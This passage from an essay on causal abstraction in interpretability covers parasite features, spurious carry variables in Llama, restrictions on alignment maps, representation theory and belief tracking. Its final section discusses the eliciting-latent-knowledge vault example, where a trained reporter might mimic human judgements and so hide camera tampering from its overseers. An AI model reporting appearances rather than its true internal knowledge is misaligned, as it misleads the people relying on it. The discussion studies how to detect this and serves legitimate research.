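$$\lambda \cdot 2\delta_{\text{disc}} > \varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}, \qquad \lambda \cdot \varepsilon_{\text{spread}} < \varepsilon_{\text{gap}}.$$

Here every input lies at least $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ from zero along the discriminative direction, on its own group's side, and $\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}$ is the largest difference between two members of the same group. Along the steering direction, the output is settled once a state is more than $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ from zero, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the furthest that any input's state lies from zero, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest distance between any input's state and a threshold. A suitable $\lambda$ exists if

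$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{spread}}} > \frac{\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}}{2\delta_{\text{disc}}}.$$

This is the theorem's separation condition. It holds easily when each group forms a tight cluster far from the other. If feminine subjects in the example ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 and masculine ones from −2.5 to −1.5, with the threshold close to zero, any $\lambda$ between about 1/3 and 1 would work. The two directions don't have to be at right angles, as long as they aren't parallel.

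The theorem also needs the network to already give the algorithm's answers, an assumption the paper does not list. The proof shows that swaps within a group leave the network's output unchanged, which agrees with the algorithm only under that assumption. The row with two feminine subjects is a counterexample to the theorem as printed.

For rotations the conditions are stricter, because a rotation has to measure and write along the same direction and can't amplify anything. One condition is that $\delta_{\text{disc}}$ exceed $\varepsilon_{\max} + \delta_{\text{steer}}$, so the groups must be further apart in absolute terms. The other limits the spread within each group, measured along both directions together, to less than $2\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. (The printed proof uses the difference of the two directions, which pushes the output the wrong way. Their sum works under the same conditions.)

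The example with gender coded as ±2 meets these conditions. With gender coded as ±0.5, a rotation fails at every angle because it can add at most half of the gender difference to the number coordinate, and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 is still singular. A linear map with $\lambda = 2$ succeeds. It changes "the man" from (−0.5, −1) to (0.5, 1), which makes the verb plural.

"The women" would also produce exactly that last state, so a check for unnatural states would not flag it. But the opposite swap, from "the man" into "the woman", gives (−0.5, −3), which no subject produces.

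### Gender and verb number in Pythia

Sutter and colleagues tested the absurd rule on Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters that handles both gender and number correctly. They worked in the residual stream at the subject's last token, the kind of location that Makelov and colleagues had recommended as safer. Their maps were slightly more powerful than rotations. Each one rotated the whole hidden state and then applied a second linear map to two of the coordinates. In practice, this second map could only stretch or shrink the plane of those coordinates along two perpendicular axes. They then swapped one of the two coordinates. They trained each map on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 others.

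This task has no single correct next word, so the experiment measured how far a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs. Maps that stretch as well as rotate had a strong effect across layers, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

A large effect does not show that a match is parasitic, so they also moved randomly chosen sentences to points all over the plane around it and recorded how the verb changed. In layer 4, where the effect was strongest, the sentences differed by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. The original sentences, both masculine and feminine, all lay in a region where moving them did not affect the verb.

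The geometry is the same as in the worked example. If we replace both coordinates of "the man" with those of "the woman", the state becomes (2, −1) and the verb stays singular. The state leaves the region where the sentences normally lie only if we swap just one slanted coordinate.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on real agreement, in which the verb is singular or plural to match its subject. The effect was strongest in layer 2, where swaps shifted the odds about 74-fold. In that layer, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs and plural subjects in the region that produces plural ones, so the same direction could both separate the inputs and control the output.

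They found another false match in Llama-3.1-8B, where the type of thing being reviewed seemed to determine whether the review was positive. The prompts were like "The concert was splendid and amazing. Overall, the sentiment is", and the rule was that entertainment is positive and food is negative. Swapping the two categories in layer 22 made the answer that fit the rule about 37 times more likely relative to the other answer. This result held for nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, whereas new names had exposed the earlier false match with an untrained Pythia model.

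### The carry in two-digit addition

Nobody would propose that a subject's gender controls the verb, so a false match there misleads no one. But people would expect to find a carry variable in addition. In the MIB benchmark, DAS failed to find it convincingly in Llama-3.1-8B, even though the model gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. If the base is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, successfully swapping the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81.

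The search seemed to succeed when the map also stretched two coordinates. In layer 20, at least 96.6% of swaps on new sums gave the predicted answer. A researcher could easily have concluded that the model has a carry variable and that rotations were too restrictive to find it.

Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. The first is that the geometry looks like that of the gender example. The carry separates the sums along one diagonal, and the answer changes by ten along the other.

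Second, they removed the two-dimensional subspace and let the model continue. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave 99.12% on average, with a variation of 0.13 points over ten trials. The model's addition therefore hardly depends on the subspace, although removing it lowers accuracy slightly more than removing random ones. However, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, networks can compensate for removed parts. If a second copy of the carry existed elsewhere, or a later layer could recompute it, accuracy would stay high even if the model normally used this subspace. The gender example doesn't allow this kind of test, because the model can't follow the rule even with nothing removed.

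The third reason seems the most persuasive. They trained new maps to make the carry change the answer by some other amount, such as 3 or 7. This worked for every number from 1 to 9, again in at least 96.6% of cases. No method of addition adds 3 or 7 because of a carry, so there is no reason to expect the model to contain these links. Since the search succeeds just as well for wrong amounts, its success for 10 isn't evidence either way about whether the carry is real.

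This undermines the evidence for a carry variable but doesn't prove that there isn't one. Either explanation given earlier for the failure of DAS could still be true. The model may encode the carry non-linearly, or it may not need one. The gender example is easier to judge because we know from English that gender doesn't determine verb number. Calling a match parasitic means claiming that the network handles the two directions independently. Sutter and colleagues don't define independence, but they suggest that either of two conditions is sufficient for it: the directions concern unrelated concepts, or moving along one doesn't affect where the output changes along the other. The carry and the tens digit are closely related concepts, so for addition the claim of independence depends on the experiments.

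### Are plain rotations safe?

The main experiments used maps slightly more powerful than rotations, so one possible response is to go back to ordinary DAS, which uses only rotations. This would have avoided the false match for the carry, because rotations never produced a high score for it. But it would also have missed any variable that needs the extra stretching.

Rotations are less reassuring for the gender rule. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more models and compared the best layer for each kind of map. The table gives their log-odds as approximate factors.

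| Model | Shift in odds, rotation | Shift in odds, rotation with stretching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8-fold | 17-fold |
| GPT-2 Medium | 13-fold | 12-fold |

In GPT-2 Medium, the rotation did as well as the more powerful map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether it had found a parasite. It probably had, unless the model has learned an unexpected connection between gender and verb number. An odds shift of this size doesn't always flip the verb, so this is weaker evidence than a high IIA would be. But Makelov and colleagues also found their direction in GPT-2 Small with ordinary DAS, and the worked example needs only a 45-degree rotation.

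## Which restrictions on the map can be defended?

Limiting the map to rotations excludes the lookup table that the theorem about unrestricted maps relies on, but it probably failed to exclude a parasite feature in GPT-2 Medium. Researchers have used or proposed eight kinds of restriction. A good restriction would exclude false matches but few real ones, and we should have a reason for choosing it other than that it gives the answers we expected.

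### The form of the map

The most common restriction limits what kind of function the map may be. The strictest version allows no change of coordinates, so each concept must have its own neurons. Sutter and colleagues note that the evidence that neurons are special in this way is mostly indirect, such as the unusually large activations of certain neurons. This version would also have rejected the match that DAS found in the network trained on the matching task.

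Linear maps, including rotations, give more freedom but still can't act as a lookup table. In a linear swap, the change to the base's hidden state depends only on the difference between source and base. This is enough to exclude the false match for four inputs. In that example the network outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and the false algorithm uses the variable $V = [x_1 \ne x_2]$. Two of the required swaps are:

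- Base (1, 0), source (0, 0). The algorithm's answer changes from 0 to 1, so the sum $h_1 + h_2$ has to rise.
- Base (1, 1), source (0, 1). The answer changes from 1 to 0, so the sum has to fall.

Source minus base is (−1, 0) in both cases, so a linear swap adds the same vector to both hidden states. Adding that vector can't raise the sum in one case and lower it in the other, so no linear map produces this match.

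The usual reason for preferring linear maps is that later layers read hidden states linearly. Each unit in the next layer starts by computing a weighted sum, so it can directly use a concept that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, report that neuroscientists use the same heuristic when comparing brains with models, although some critics consider linear maps too permissive there and others consider them needlessly restrictive. They add that linear maps may be more likely to pick out states native to the network.

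I don't want to overstate this reason, and neither do they: a weighted sum is only the first step of what a layer does.

In the tiny network for the matching task, "the first pair differ" doesn't lie along any direction of the inputs, but the first layer computes it by rectifying two weighted sums. A defender of linearity can reply that the network has the concept only from the first layer on, and that the linear rule rightly separates what the network has computed from the raw information it receives. That seems sensible, but it is a convention, because a rule that allowed one rectified step would place the same concept a layer earlier.

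Linear reading also doesn't fully justify a linear map. It gives us some reason to expect that we can measure concepts along a direction and steer outputs along one, but no reason to think that a particular pair of these directions belongs to the same variable. A parasite feature is a pair of directions that don't belong to the same variable.

Linearity is easier to defend on practical grounds. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model encodes non-linearly. However, most searches have tested only for linear encodings, so they would have missed a non-linear one.

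Rotations exclude some parasites because they have to measure and write along the same direction, but this protection depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the example where a subject's gender seems to control the verb, a rotation can produce the false match when the gender coordinate is ±2 but not when it is ±0.5. The two networks compute the same function, since multiplying the coordinate by four and dividing every later weight that reads it by four turns the ±0.5 network into the ±2 network. General linear maps can absorb this rescaling, but they allow the parasite in both networks.

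Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, explicitly requires insensitivity to such rescaling and fixes the map in advance instead of learning it. The method keeps some units of a trained network and replaces each of the others with a constant or a weighted sum of kept units plus a constant. The remaining weights can absorb the replacements. For example, if a unit feeds the next layer through weights $w$ and we fix it at $c$, we can delete it and add $cw$ to the next layer's constant terms. The smaller network that results is the high-level model, and the map reads off the kept units. Nobody can tune such a map to produce a match, and Asiaee presents this as a way to avoid the theorem's problem.

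An existing pruning method removes the units whose activations vary least, so rescaling a unit can change whether it is removed. Asiaee multiplies the variance by the squared size of the unit's outgoing weights, which cancels the scale. When Asiaee rescaled units by factors between 0.01 and 100, the existing method's choices for equivalent networks had an overlap of 0.35, about what random choice would give. With the new score, the choices were identical.

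Asiaee also proves a lower bound on IIA. Suppose that after every swap the original network's top answer leads the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, and let $D$ be the average squared error in the smaller network's answer scores. Then

$$\mathrm{IIA} \ge 1 - \frac{4D}{\gamma^2},$$

because the top answer can't change unless some score is off by at least $\gamma/2$. With a lead of 2 and an error of 0.05, IIA is at least 95%. If some swaps leave two answers nearly tied, the guarantee weakens.

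However, the variables in this high-level model are neurons, which need not stand for anything a person would recognise. To test for a human concept, a researcher would have to add a map from the kept units to the concept, and would again have to decide which maps to allow.

### A charge for complexity

Researchers could instead allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Sutter and colleagues list several precedents from the debate about probes. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues proposed comparing the accuracy that probes reach at each level of complexity, and Voita and Titov proposed minimum description length, which counts the bits needed to convey the labels with a probe's help, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

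Part of an accuracy–complexity curve already exists for alignment maps. In Pythia, the maps needed for a near-perfect score became simpler as training went on. A measure of complexity should count a map's width and the number of coordinates per variable as well as its depth, because scores in the matching network also rose when Sutter and colleagues increased either one.

Such a curve doesn't determine how complex the map should be. If a linear map scores 85% and a two-layer map scores 97%, whether the extra 12 points justify the extra layer depends on how likely we think it is that the network encodes the concept non-linearly, which is often what we were trying to find out. This is why researchers haven't agreed on how much extra accuracy justifies added complexity, in probes or in alignment maps.

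Description length measures everything in bits, but the number of bits depends on the language in which we describe the map. The theorem's map is enormous when written as a table but can be short when written as a program. The program finds the input that each coordinate came from, runs the algorithm with the swapped value, and chooses an unused hidden state that gives the right answer. It is slow, but it need not be much longer than the algorithm and the network it refers to. Penalizing length alone might therefore allow the map that the penalty was meant to exclude. Penalizing running time would work better against this map.

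Neither would catch parasite features. The same kind of map, a rotation with two stretched coordinates, matched Pythia to both the real rule for number agreement and the absurd gender rule.

Geiger and colleagues defend simplicity on the grounds that humans and neural networks both seem to favour compact solutions when they learn, so a compact algorithm is a better guess about what a network has learned. This is a reason to prefer simple algorithms, but a simple algorithm can still get a perfect score only because the map is complicated.

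### Controls that ought to fail

A control repeats the search where it should find nothing, such as on an untrained network or a task with arbitrary labels. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark of grammatical tasks by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, extended control tasks from probing to causal interventions. Sutter and colleagues cite it and the original DAS experiments as evidence that searches sometimes beat chance even on random networks.

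Controls are needed because a search that succeeds whether or not the variable exists gives no evidence for the variable. A researcher can subtract the control score from the real one. For the supposed carry variable in Llama, the controls trained to change the answer by a wrong amount scored so high that the real score can beat them by at most 3.4 percentage points.

The choice of control matters because random labels test whether a map can memorise, whereas a parasite feature relies on a regular difference between groups of inputs. The control that exposed the carry kept the same groups of inputs and changed only the effect on the output. A control that uses an untrained network might miss a parasite, since training may have created the directions that the parasite links.

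If a control also succeeds, the variable may still be present, but this search can't establish whether it is. With unrestricted maps, nearly every control would succeed, so the rule would discard real matches along with false ones.

### New inputs

Almost everyone agrees that a map should work on inputs that weren't used to find it. Applying this rule exposed the false match with an untrained Pythia model, because the match disappeared when the test sentences used new names.

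The rule restricts how researchers find a map, not which maps are acceptable. The theorem's map covers every input on the list, so it would pass on any of them. The rule excludes maps that overfit the sample they were learned from. Sutter and colleagues point out that some of their learned maps did generalise to unseen data, and that nobody yet knows why.

A parasite feature can pass the test when the new inputs are of the same kind as the original ones, as happened with the reviews. The test therefore needs inputs that differ from the original ones in a way that is irrelevant to the algorithm.

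Huang and colleagues used such inputs in 2025. As Geiger and colleagues describe the study, a model might be asked whether a price lies between two numbers, with the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, but it could lead a model to answer wrongly. Huang and colleagues located causal variables using only linear maps, and those variables helped predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it matched the new question to an algorithm it already used.

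This is good evidence that some linear matches hold beyond the examples used to find them. It doesn't show whether false matches found with more powerful maps would have predicted less well, because all the maps were linear.

The rule can also reject a real variable, because a network may use a concept only for familiar inputs and handle unusual ones by another method. The match should then fail on the unusual inputs, and the right response is to limit the claim to familiar inputs.

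### States the network produces by itself

Another rule requires a swap to leave the network in a state it could have reached without intervention. Otherwise, the swap may activate a mechanism that no real input uses.

In its exact form, this rule excludes the theorem's map. In the four-input example, the natural hidden states already represent the unmixed pairs of coordinates, so an invertible map must send the 12 mixed pairs to states that no input produces.

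In practice, researchers can only require states to be *close* to natural ones, which is a much weaker restriction. With base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the algorithm has $x_1 = 1$ and $V = 0$ after the swap, as it does for the ordinary input (1, 1). The map can send this mixed pair to (1.001, 1), right next to the natural state for (1, 1), instead of to the distant state (5, 0). The other mixed pairs can also go next to natural states, and every output is still correct. This version would pass a check with any tolerance above zero, including one like Grant and colleagues' penalty, which compares each altered state with natural states that have the same values of the algorithm's variables.

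A linear map can't place each mixed pair separately, so the rule is more useful when the map must also be linear. The rule would flag the gender example, where the swaps produce states unlike those of any subject in the test. But Sutter and colleagues note that a swapped state may be one the model produces on other inputs. A researcher will flag fewer parasites by comparing swapped states with every state the model ever produces than by comparing them only with states from the test sentences.

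The exact rule would also exclude many real matches, because swaps so often produce unnatural states, as Grant and colleagues showed.

### Is the variable needed?

Swaps show that a variable is sufficient to change the output. We can also require it to be necessary, meaning that removing it damages the behaviour it is meant to explain. The supposed carry variable in Llama did badly on this test, because removing its subspace barely affected the model's addition.

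The theorem's map passes this test. In the four-input example, we can remove the information in $V$'s coordinate by fixing it at its value for the input (0, 0). The network's answers for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then change from 0, 0, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1. The answer for (1, 0) is now wrong, and all four match the algorithm's answers when $V$ is always 0. The network therefore seems to depend on $V$, even though it never computed $V$.

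Parasites can pass too, depending on the method of removal. In the gender example, "the man" has the hidden state (−2, −1) and "the woman" has (2, −1), and the network uses a plural verb when the second coordinate is positive. Deleting the component along the parasite's 45° direction changes "the man" to (−0.5, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural and the false variable looks necessary. Replacing that component with its average over the two states instead gives (−1, 0) and (1, −2), so both verbs stay singular and the variable looks unnecessary.

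Real variables can also fail a test of necessity, since networks can compensate for removed parts. Necessity is therefore useful supporting evidence but would be a poor rule for accepting or rejecting every match.

### Constraints from outside the network

Knowledge of English grammar is enough to reject the gender match, without measuring anything in Pythia.

Linguistic theory can also make positive predictions. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald's 2025 study looked at English filler–gap constructions, such as questions and relative clauses, where a phrase appears away from where we interpret it. Linguists analyze these constructions in related ways, which suggests that a variable found in one should also work in others. The study used causal interventions and found structure that the constructions share. There is no particular reason to expect an arbitrary map to follow such a grouping.

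Philosophers have suggested more general constraints of this type. Some would count only "natural" states of a system. Others would decide on independent grounds what its internal states represent, and accept only maps that agree with those representations. Geiger and colleagues point out that such constraints need a justification beyond causal control, since even a contrived map provides control.

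The main danger of relying on outside theory is that it can exclude discoveries. Llama adds months by computing an ordinary sum first, whereas anyone relying on the structure of the calendar would have expected it to add around a cycle of twelve. Theory can also favour a false match, as textbook arithmetic does for the carry. Finally, theory restricts the choice of algorithm more than the choice of map. For example, powerful maps matched untrained models to an algorithm for completing sentences with the right name, and nothing in linguistics rules out that algorithm.

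### Groups that can be identified

The last restriction concerns which coordinates belong together. A representation is identifiable if the training method and its assumptions determine it, except for some harmless differences. Mathematicians have proved that blocks of coordinates are identifiable in some specially designed models. Two such models that are trained successfully must have the same blocks, but the order of the blocks and the coordinates inside each one can differ.

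Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask when a constructive abstraction survives such differences. They assume that each block corresponds to one concept and that an intervention always sets a whole block. They prove that every abstraction built on the blocks survives any invertible change within a block and any reordering of coordinates that keeps track of which block each came from. Combinations of these changes also preserve every abstraction, but any other change breaks at least one.

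Their simplest counterexample has two binary variables, each forming its own block. We replace $(x_1, x_2)$ with

$$(y_1, y_2) = (x_1 \oplus x_2,\; x_2),$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. No information is lost, but fixing $x_1$ at 0 now means setting $y_1$ equal to whatever $y_2$ is. This isn't a matter of fixing a variable at a constant, and recovering $x_1$ takes both new variables. The translated models still agree exactly, but the separate groups are gone.

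The false match for four inputs fails if we require whole blocks. With each hidden unit as its own block, swapping $h_1$ gives the predicted output for 10 of the 16 pairs, and swapping $h_2$ does so for 12. Swapping both units as one block also gives the predicted output for 12 pairs, the same as making no swap. Scrambling the coordinates inside the combined block doesn't help, because the swap has to replace all of them.

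Zaghw and colleagues also transferred interventions between independently trained models in a small experiment with artificial data, and the effects stayed approximately the same.

The guarantee applies only after someone has matched the blocks to concepts, so it doesn't establish whether that matching is right. Sutter and colleagues argue that a match could be perfectly identifiable and still be parasitic. The proofs that blocks are identifiable cover particular model designs under particular assumptions, and there is no such proof for an ordinary language model.

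### Comparing the restrictions

In the table, "example" means that a worked example proves the point for that case only.

| Restriction | Does it block the theorem's map? | Does it block parasite features? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | Yes (proved, example) | Mostly, unless a neuron happens to mix the two directions (argued) |
| Rotations | Yes (proved, example) | Some (proved, example); blocked the carry but probably not gender in GPT-2 Medium (measured) |
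| All linear maps | Yes (proved, example) | No (proved under conditions, and measured) |
| Map fixed in advance, reading off neurons | Yes (proved, example) | Mostly, since nobody searches for a match (argued) |
| Charge for complexity | Depends on how we count it (argued) | No, real agreement used the same kind of map (measured) |
| Controls | Yes, but they discard real matches too (argued) | Changing the output exposed the carry (measured); untrained networks may not help (argued) |
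| New inputs | No (proved), but one learned map failed on new names (measured) | No, for new words of the same kind (measured) |
| Natural states | Only if the rule is exact (proved, example) | Some (argued) |
| Necessity | No (proved, example) | Counted against the carry (measured), but can miss others (proved, example) |
| Outside theory | Only for implausible algorithms (argued) | Catches gender but not the carry (argued) |
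| Identifiable groups | Yes, if the groups come first (proved, example) | No (argued) |

Restrictions on the map's form are effective against the theorem's map, but most of the evidence against particular parasites comes from controls and from removing the variable. It therefore makes more sense to combine several restrictions than to look for one that is sufficient on its own.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) takes this approach in response to the theorem. It proposes a measure of how well two models agree, acknowledges that a contrived map could still pass, and lists three partial safeguards. The first is to give each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, the second is to penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and the third is to intervene on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single interventions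 miss. The third doesn't help against the theorem's map, because the proof already covers swaps of several variables. The second is more promising, since the map depends on a spare coordinate that carries a complete code for the input. But a real network also carries a great deal that any simple algorithm leaves out, so a strict penalty would reject real matches too.

### One rule for every network?

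Researchers who combine restrictions still have to decide whether to use the same combination everywhere. Geiger and colleagues think the right restrictions may differ markedly between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks, because a good explanation depends on what its users need. Users who want to control a network can use any map that works, but those who want to make predictions need one that reflects how the network itself works and learns.

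Sutter and colleagues also recommend deciding case by case. In their paper on the theorem, they suggest using linear maps when there is reason to think the concept is linear, and otherwise trading off accuracy against complexity. In *Parasite Features*, they encourage researchers to try more powerful maps when simple ones fail, as long as they check carefully for parasites.

A fixed rule would prevent researchers from loosening their restrictions until a favoured algorithm fits. The carry shows how easily this could happen. Rotations failed and a slightly more powerful map succeeded, but the success meant very little. A fixed rule would also make scores comparable between networks. But any fixed limit on the form of the map will be wrong for some network. If we allow only rotations, we may miss a variable because of the scale of one coordinate, and if we allow only linear maps, we will miss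 a concept that a network encodes non-linearly.

Geiger and colleagues seem right that the purpose of an analysis should decide which restrictions matter. Researchers can still state the purpose, the permitted maps and the controls before the search begins, and report any change made after seeing the scores as a new hypothesis that needs new tests. If the purpose is to predict behaviour, a reasonable starting point is a linear map, a control that keeps the input groups but changes the predicted output, and a test on a new kind of input. A spurious match could still pass if nobody thought of the right control.

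## Does a match settle which internal variable stands for a human concept?

If researchers fix their restrictions in advance and find a match that survives every control they can think of, they can say that part of the network has the same causes and effects that the concept has in an algorithm. This doesn't settle whether that part stands for the concept. Philosophers were asking that question about brains long before anyone asked it about language models.

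### Three conditions for representing a property

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) adapts three conditions from that older debate to language models. An internal state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property. Geiger and colleagues adopt the same conditions. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

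An example from Harding shows why the third condition is needed. When BERT classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". We might explain the error by saying that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT stands for the word's part of speech and has the wrong value here. For Harding, a state is wrong if it leads later layers to treat the input as having a property the input lacks.

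We cannot call a state wrong based only on the information it carries. *Use and usability* (2026) illustrates this with a person wearing prisms over their eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's internal state depends on the scene as closely as anyone else's, so it carries just as much information.

A causal-abstraction match meets the first two conditions. Any part of a network that corresponds to $B_2$ in the psychologists' algorithm carries information about whether the second pair match, and the swaps show that the network uses that information.

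The third condition is harder to meet because writing the exception into the algorithm removes the error, as it does for the matching network that gets one pair wrong. If the variable stood for "this word is a noun other than 'waltzes'", it might match BERT perfectly, but then BERT would have made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues conclude that, for inner variables, the possibility of error seems to depend on giving some less accurate abstractions priority over others.

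Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue written for interpretability researchers, gives a standard example in which someone sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. If a mental state means whatever causes it, this person's state means "horse, or cow at night", so the person has not made a mistake.

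Interpreting the state as "horse" needs a justification other than the fit. The dialogue suggests looking at what training optimised the state to do, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails. A commenter replies that the mistake lies in the predictions, because someone who expects a torch to reveal a horse and then sees a cow was wrong. Geiger and colleagues add that the larger system might treat its own response as an error and correct it. These standards require evidence about training, later predictions or correction, which interchange interventions on one set of inputs don't provide.

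Another response is to drop the third condition, that the state can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) does this, but still requires that the system can exploit the information and that this enables robust behaviour. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else incorrectly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so accuracy and error don't by themselves explain success and failure. This seems right, but the example assumes the map is of Toronto even where it is wrong. When we don't yet know what an internal state is about, we need some standard of error to find out.

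### Meaning has to start at the inputs and outputs

The discussion of $B_2$ also assumed that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, an assumption Geiger and colleagues state openly. $B_2$ can mean "these two faces have the same expression" only because $A_3$ and $A_4$ stand for expressions. If we connected the same circuit to voting buttons, $B_2$ would mean "these two people voted the same way".

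We can even reverse the meaning of $B_2$ without changing the circuit. Suppose that 1 stands for a smile in $A_3$ but for a frown in $A_4$. Then $B_2$ is 1 when the expressions differ. No swap inside the circuit could reveal this change, because all the numbers stay the same. But if we know that $C = 1$ means "yes, the two pairs are alike", we have a good reason to reject the reversed reading, because under it the circuit gives the wrong answer every time.

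The range of inputs also matters. If the child who succeeds with shapes and faces failed with arrows, Geiger and colleagues would conclude that the child's inner variable represents sameness only within a limited domain.

A language model's inputs and outputs are words, and Yetman leaves open whether the model's internal states represent features of the text or of the world the text describes.

### Does a language model represent beliefs?

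Psychologists test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs. Language models do well on some of these tests, but the scores are hard to interpret. Millière and Buckner describe one study in which GPT-3 performed about as well as nine-year-olds, and another in which small changes to the questions made language models do much worse. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses interchange interventions to study how models arrive at their answers.

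In the stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or "unknown" if that character has no way of telling. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the story also said who could see whom. The swaps used only stories that the model answered correctly.

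Prakash and colleagues proposed this algorithm:

1. Number each character, container and drink according to whether it came first or second.
2. Store with each drink the numbers of its character and container.
3. When the question comes, look up the numbers of the character and container it names, find the drink with the same stored numbers, and retrieve that drink's own number.
4. Use this number to find the drink, and output its name.

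One test examines the last two steps. The base story is the one above, with a question about Carla's cup, so the answer is "coffee". In the source story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. The researchers copied the hidden state at the final token, a colon, from the source run into the base run. If that state already contains the name of the drink, the answer should become "tea". If it contains only the number "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer".

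Both outcomes occurred, depending on the layer. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases, so the model seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. Neither run normally produces "beer", so the swap cannot simply have copied the source run's answer. The effect also appeared when the researchers swapped the whole hidden state, which involves no learned map that could have created the match.

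A further test changed the character and container numbers where the story first mentions them. The researchers predicted that the change would reach both the numbers stored with the drinks and the numbers used for the question, so the two would still agree and the answer would stay the same. If they also froze the hidden states at the drinks, only the question's copy would change, and the answer should switch to the other drink. The results fit both predictions, with the switch appearing at layers 20 to 34. Two other models, with 14 billion and 405 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

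This is strong evidence for the lookup procedure but weaker evidence about belief. No variable in the algorithm stands for a belief, and the closest is the stored link between a character, a container and a drink. In these stories, characters know what they poured or saw someone pour and have no belief about the rest, so nobody believes anything false. After every swap, a record of what each character did or saw would therefore give the same answer as a record of what each one believes.

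Separating the two requires a story in which someone is mistaken. Prakash and colleagues ran some of their swaps on BigToM, an existing set of stories that includes false beliefs. They found similar effects at similar layers and called this preliminary evidence. However, the subspaces differed significantly from those in the first set of stories. If a concept is a unit that the network reuses across contexts, this difference is evidence against a single variable for belief, though the network may follow the same general procedure in both sets.

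In the stories about who can see whom, when Bob can watch Carla, the model retrieves something about Carla that changes its answer about Bob. Prakash and colleagues suspect that it is her number, but they can't tell from stories with only two characters. Adding a third might have helped, but none of the three models could then reliably answer the visibility questions.

### Which variable means "the diamond is in the room"?

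The owners of the guarded vault need a variable that is right when the footage is misleading. Their own model of the situation might have a variable $D$ for whether the diamond is present and $K$ for whether the camera is working. If a tampered camera always shows a diamond, then

$$\text{image} = [D = 1 \text{ or } K = 0], \qquad \text{answer} = D,$$

where the image is 1 if it shows a diamond and 0 if it shows an empty pedestal.

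The predictor outputs footage, not answers, so swaps inside it can be checked only against the footage. To get answers, Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra part, the reporter, on questions that people can answer. They want a "direct translator", which reads $D$ from the predictor's internal state, but fear getting a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give identical answers wherever people judge correctly. Where people make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

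Suppose the predictor has variables for the diamond and the camera. It combines them into a third variable, "the camera will show a diamond", and produces the footage from that. We can test both the diamond variable and this third variable, the rival, as candidates for $D$, using three runs: the diamond is safe, a thief takes it in plain view, or a thief takes it after tampering with the camera. The table gives the image that the owners' model predicts after each swap of $D$. Swapping the diamond variable always produces this image. Where swapping the rival produces a different image, the table shows that image in brackets.

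| Base run | Source: safe | Source: open theft | Source: hidden theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Diamond | Empty | Empty (rival: diamond) |
| Open theft | Diamond | Empty | Empty (rival: diamond) |
| Hidden theft | Diamond | Diamond (rival: empty) | Diamond |

The diamond variable passes all nine swaps. The rival passes six, which is no better than swapping nothing. But all three swaps that the rival fails involve the hidden theft, and both candidates pass all four swaps between the other two runs.

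The owners can use the hidden theft only if they know it was a theft. If they are fooled, they will label it as a safe run with a working camera. They will then expect a diamond whenever that run is the source of a swap, and an empty pedestal when they copy the open theft into it. With these labels, the rival variable passes all nine swaps and the diamond variable passes six, so the owners would choose the wrong variable.

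### What the swaps can rule out

Even so, the owners can learn more from swaps than from questions and answers. A human simulator contains a variable for what a person would conclude, but it computes that variable from the finished footage. Swapping the variable never changes the footage, so the variable passes only two of the four swaps between the safe run and the open theft. The owners can therefore reject it using only runs they understand, even though the simulator's answers on those runs are all correct.

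This doesn't remove every variable that tracks appearances. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. What people will believe is then settled before the diamond's fate is, so a variable for that belief could come early in the computation and affect the footage, as the rival does.

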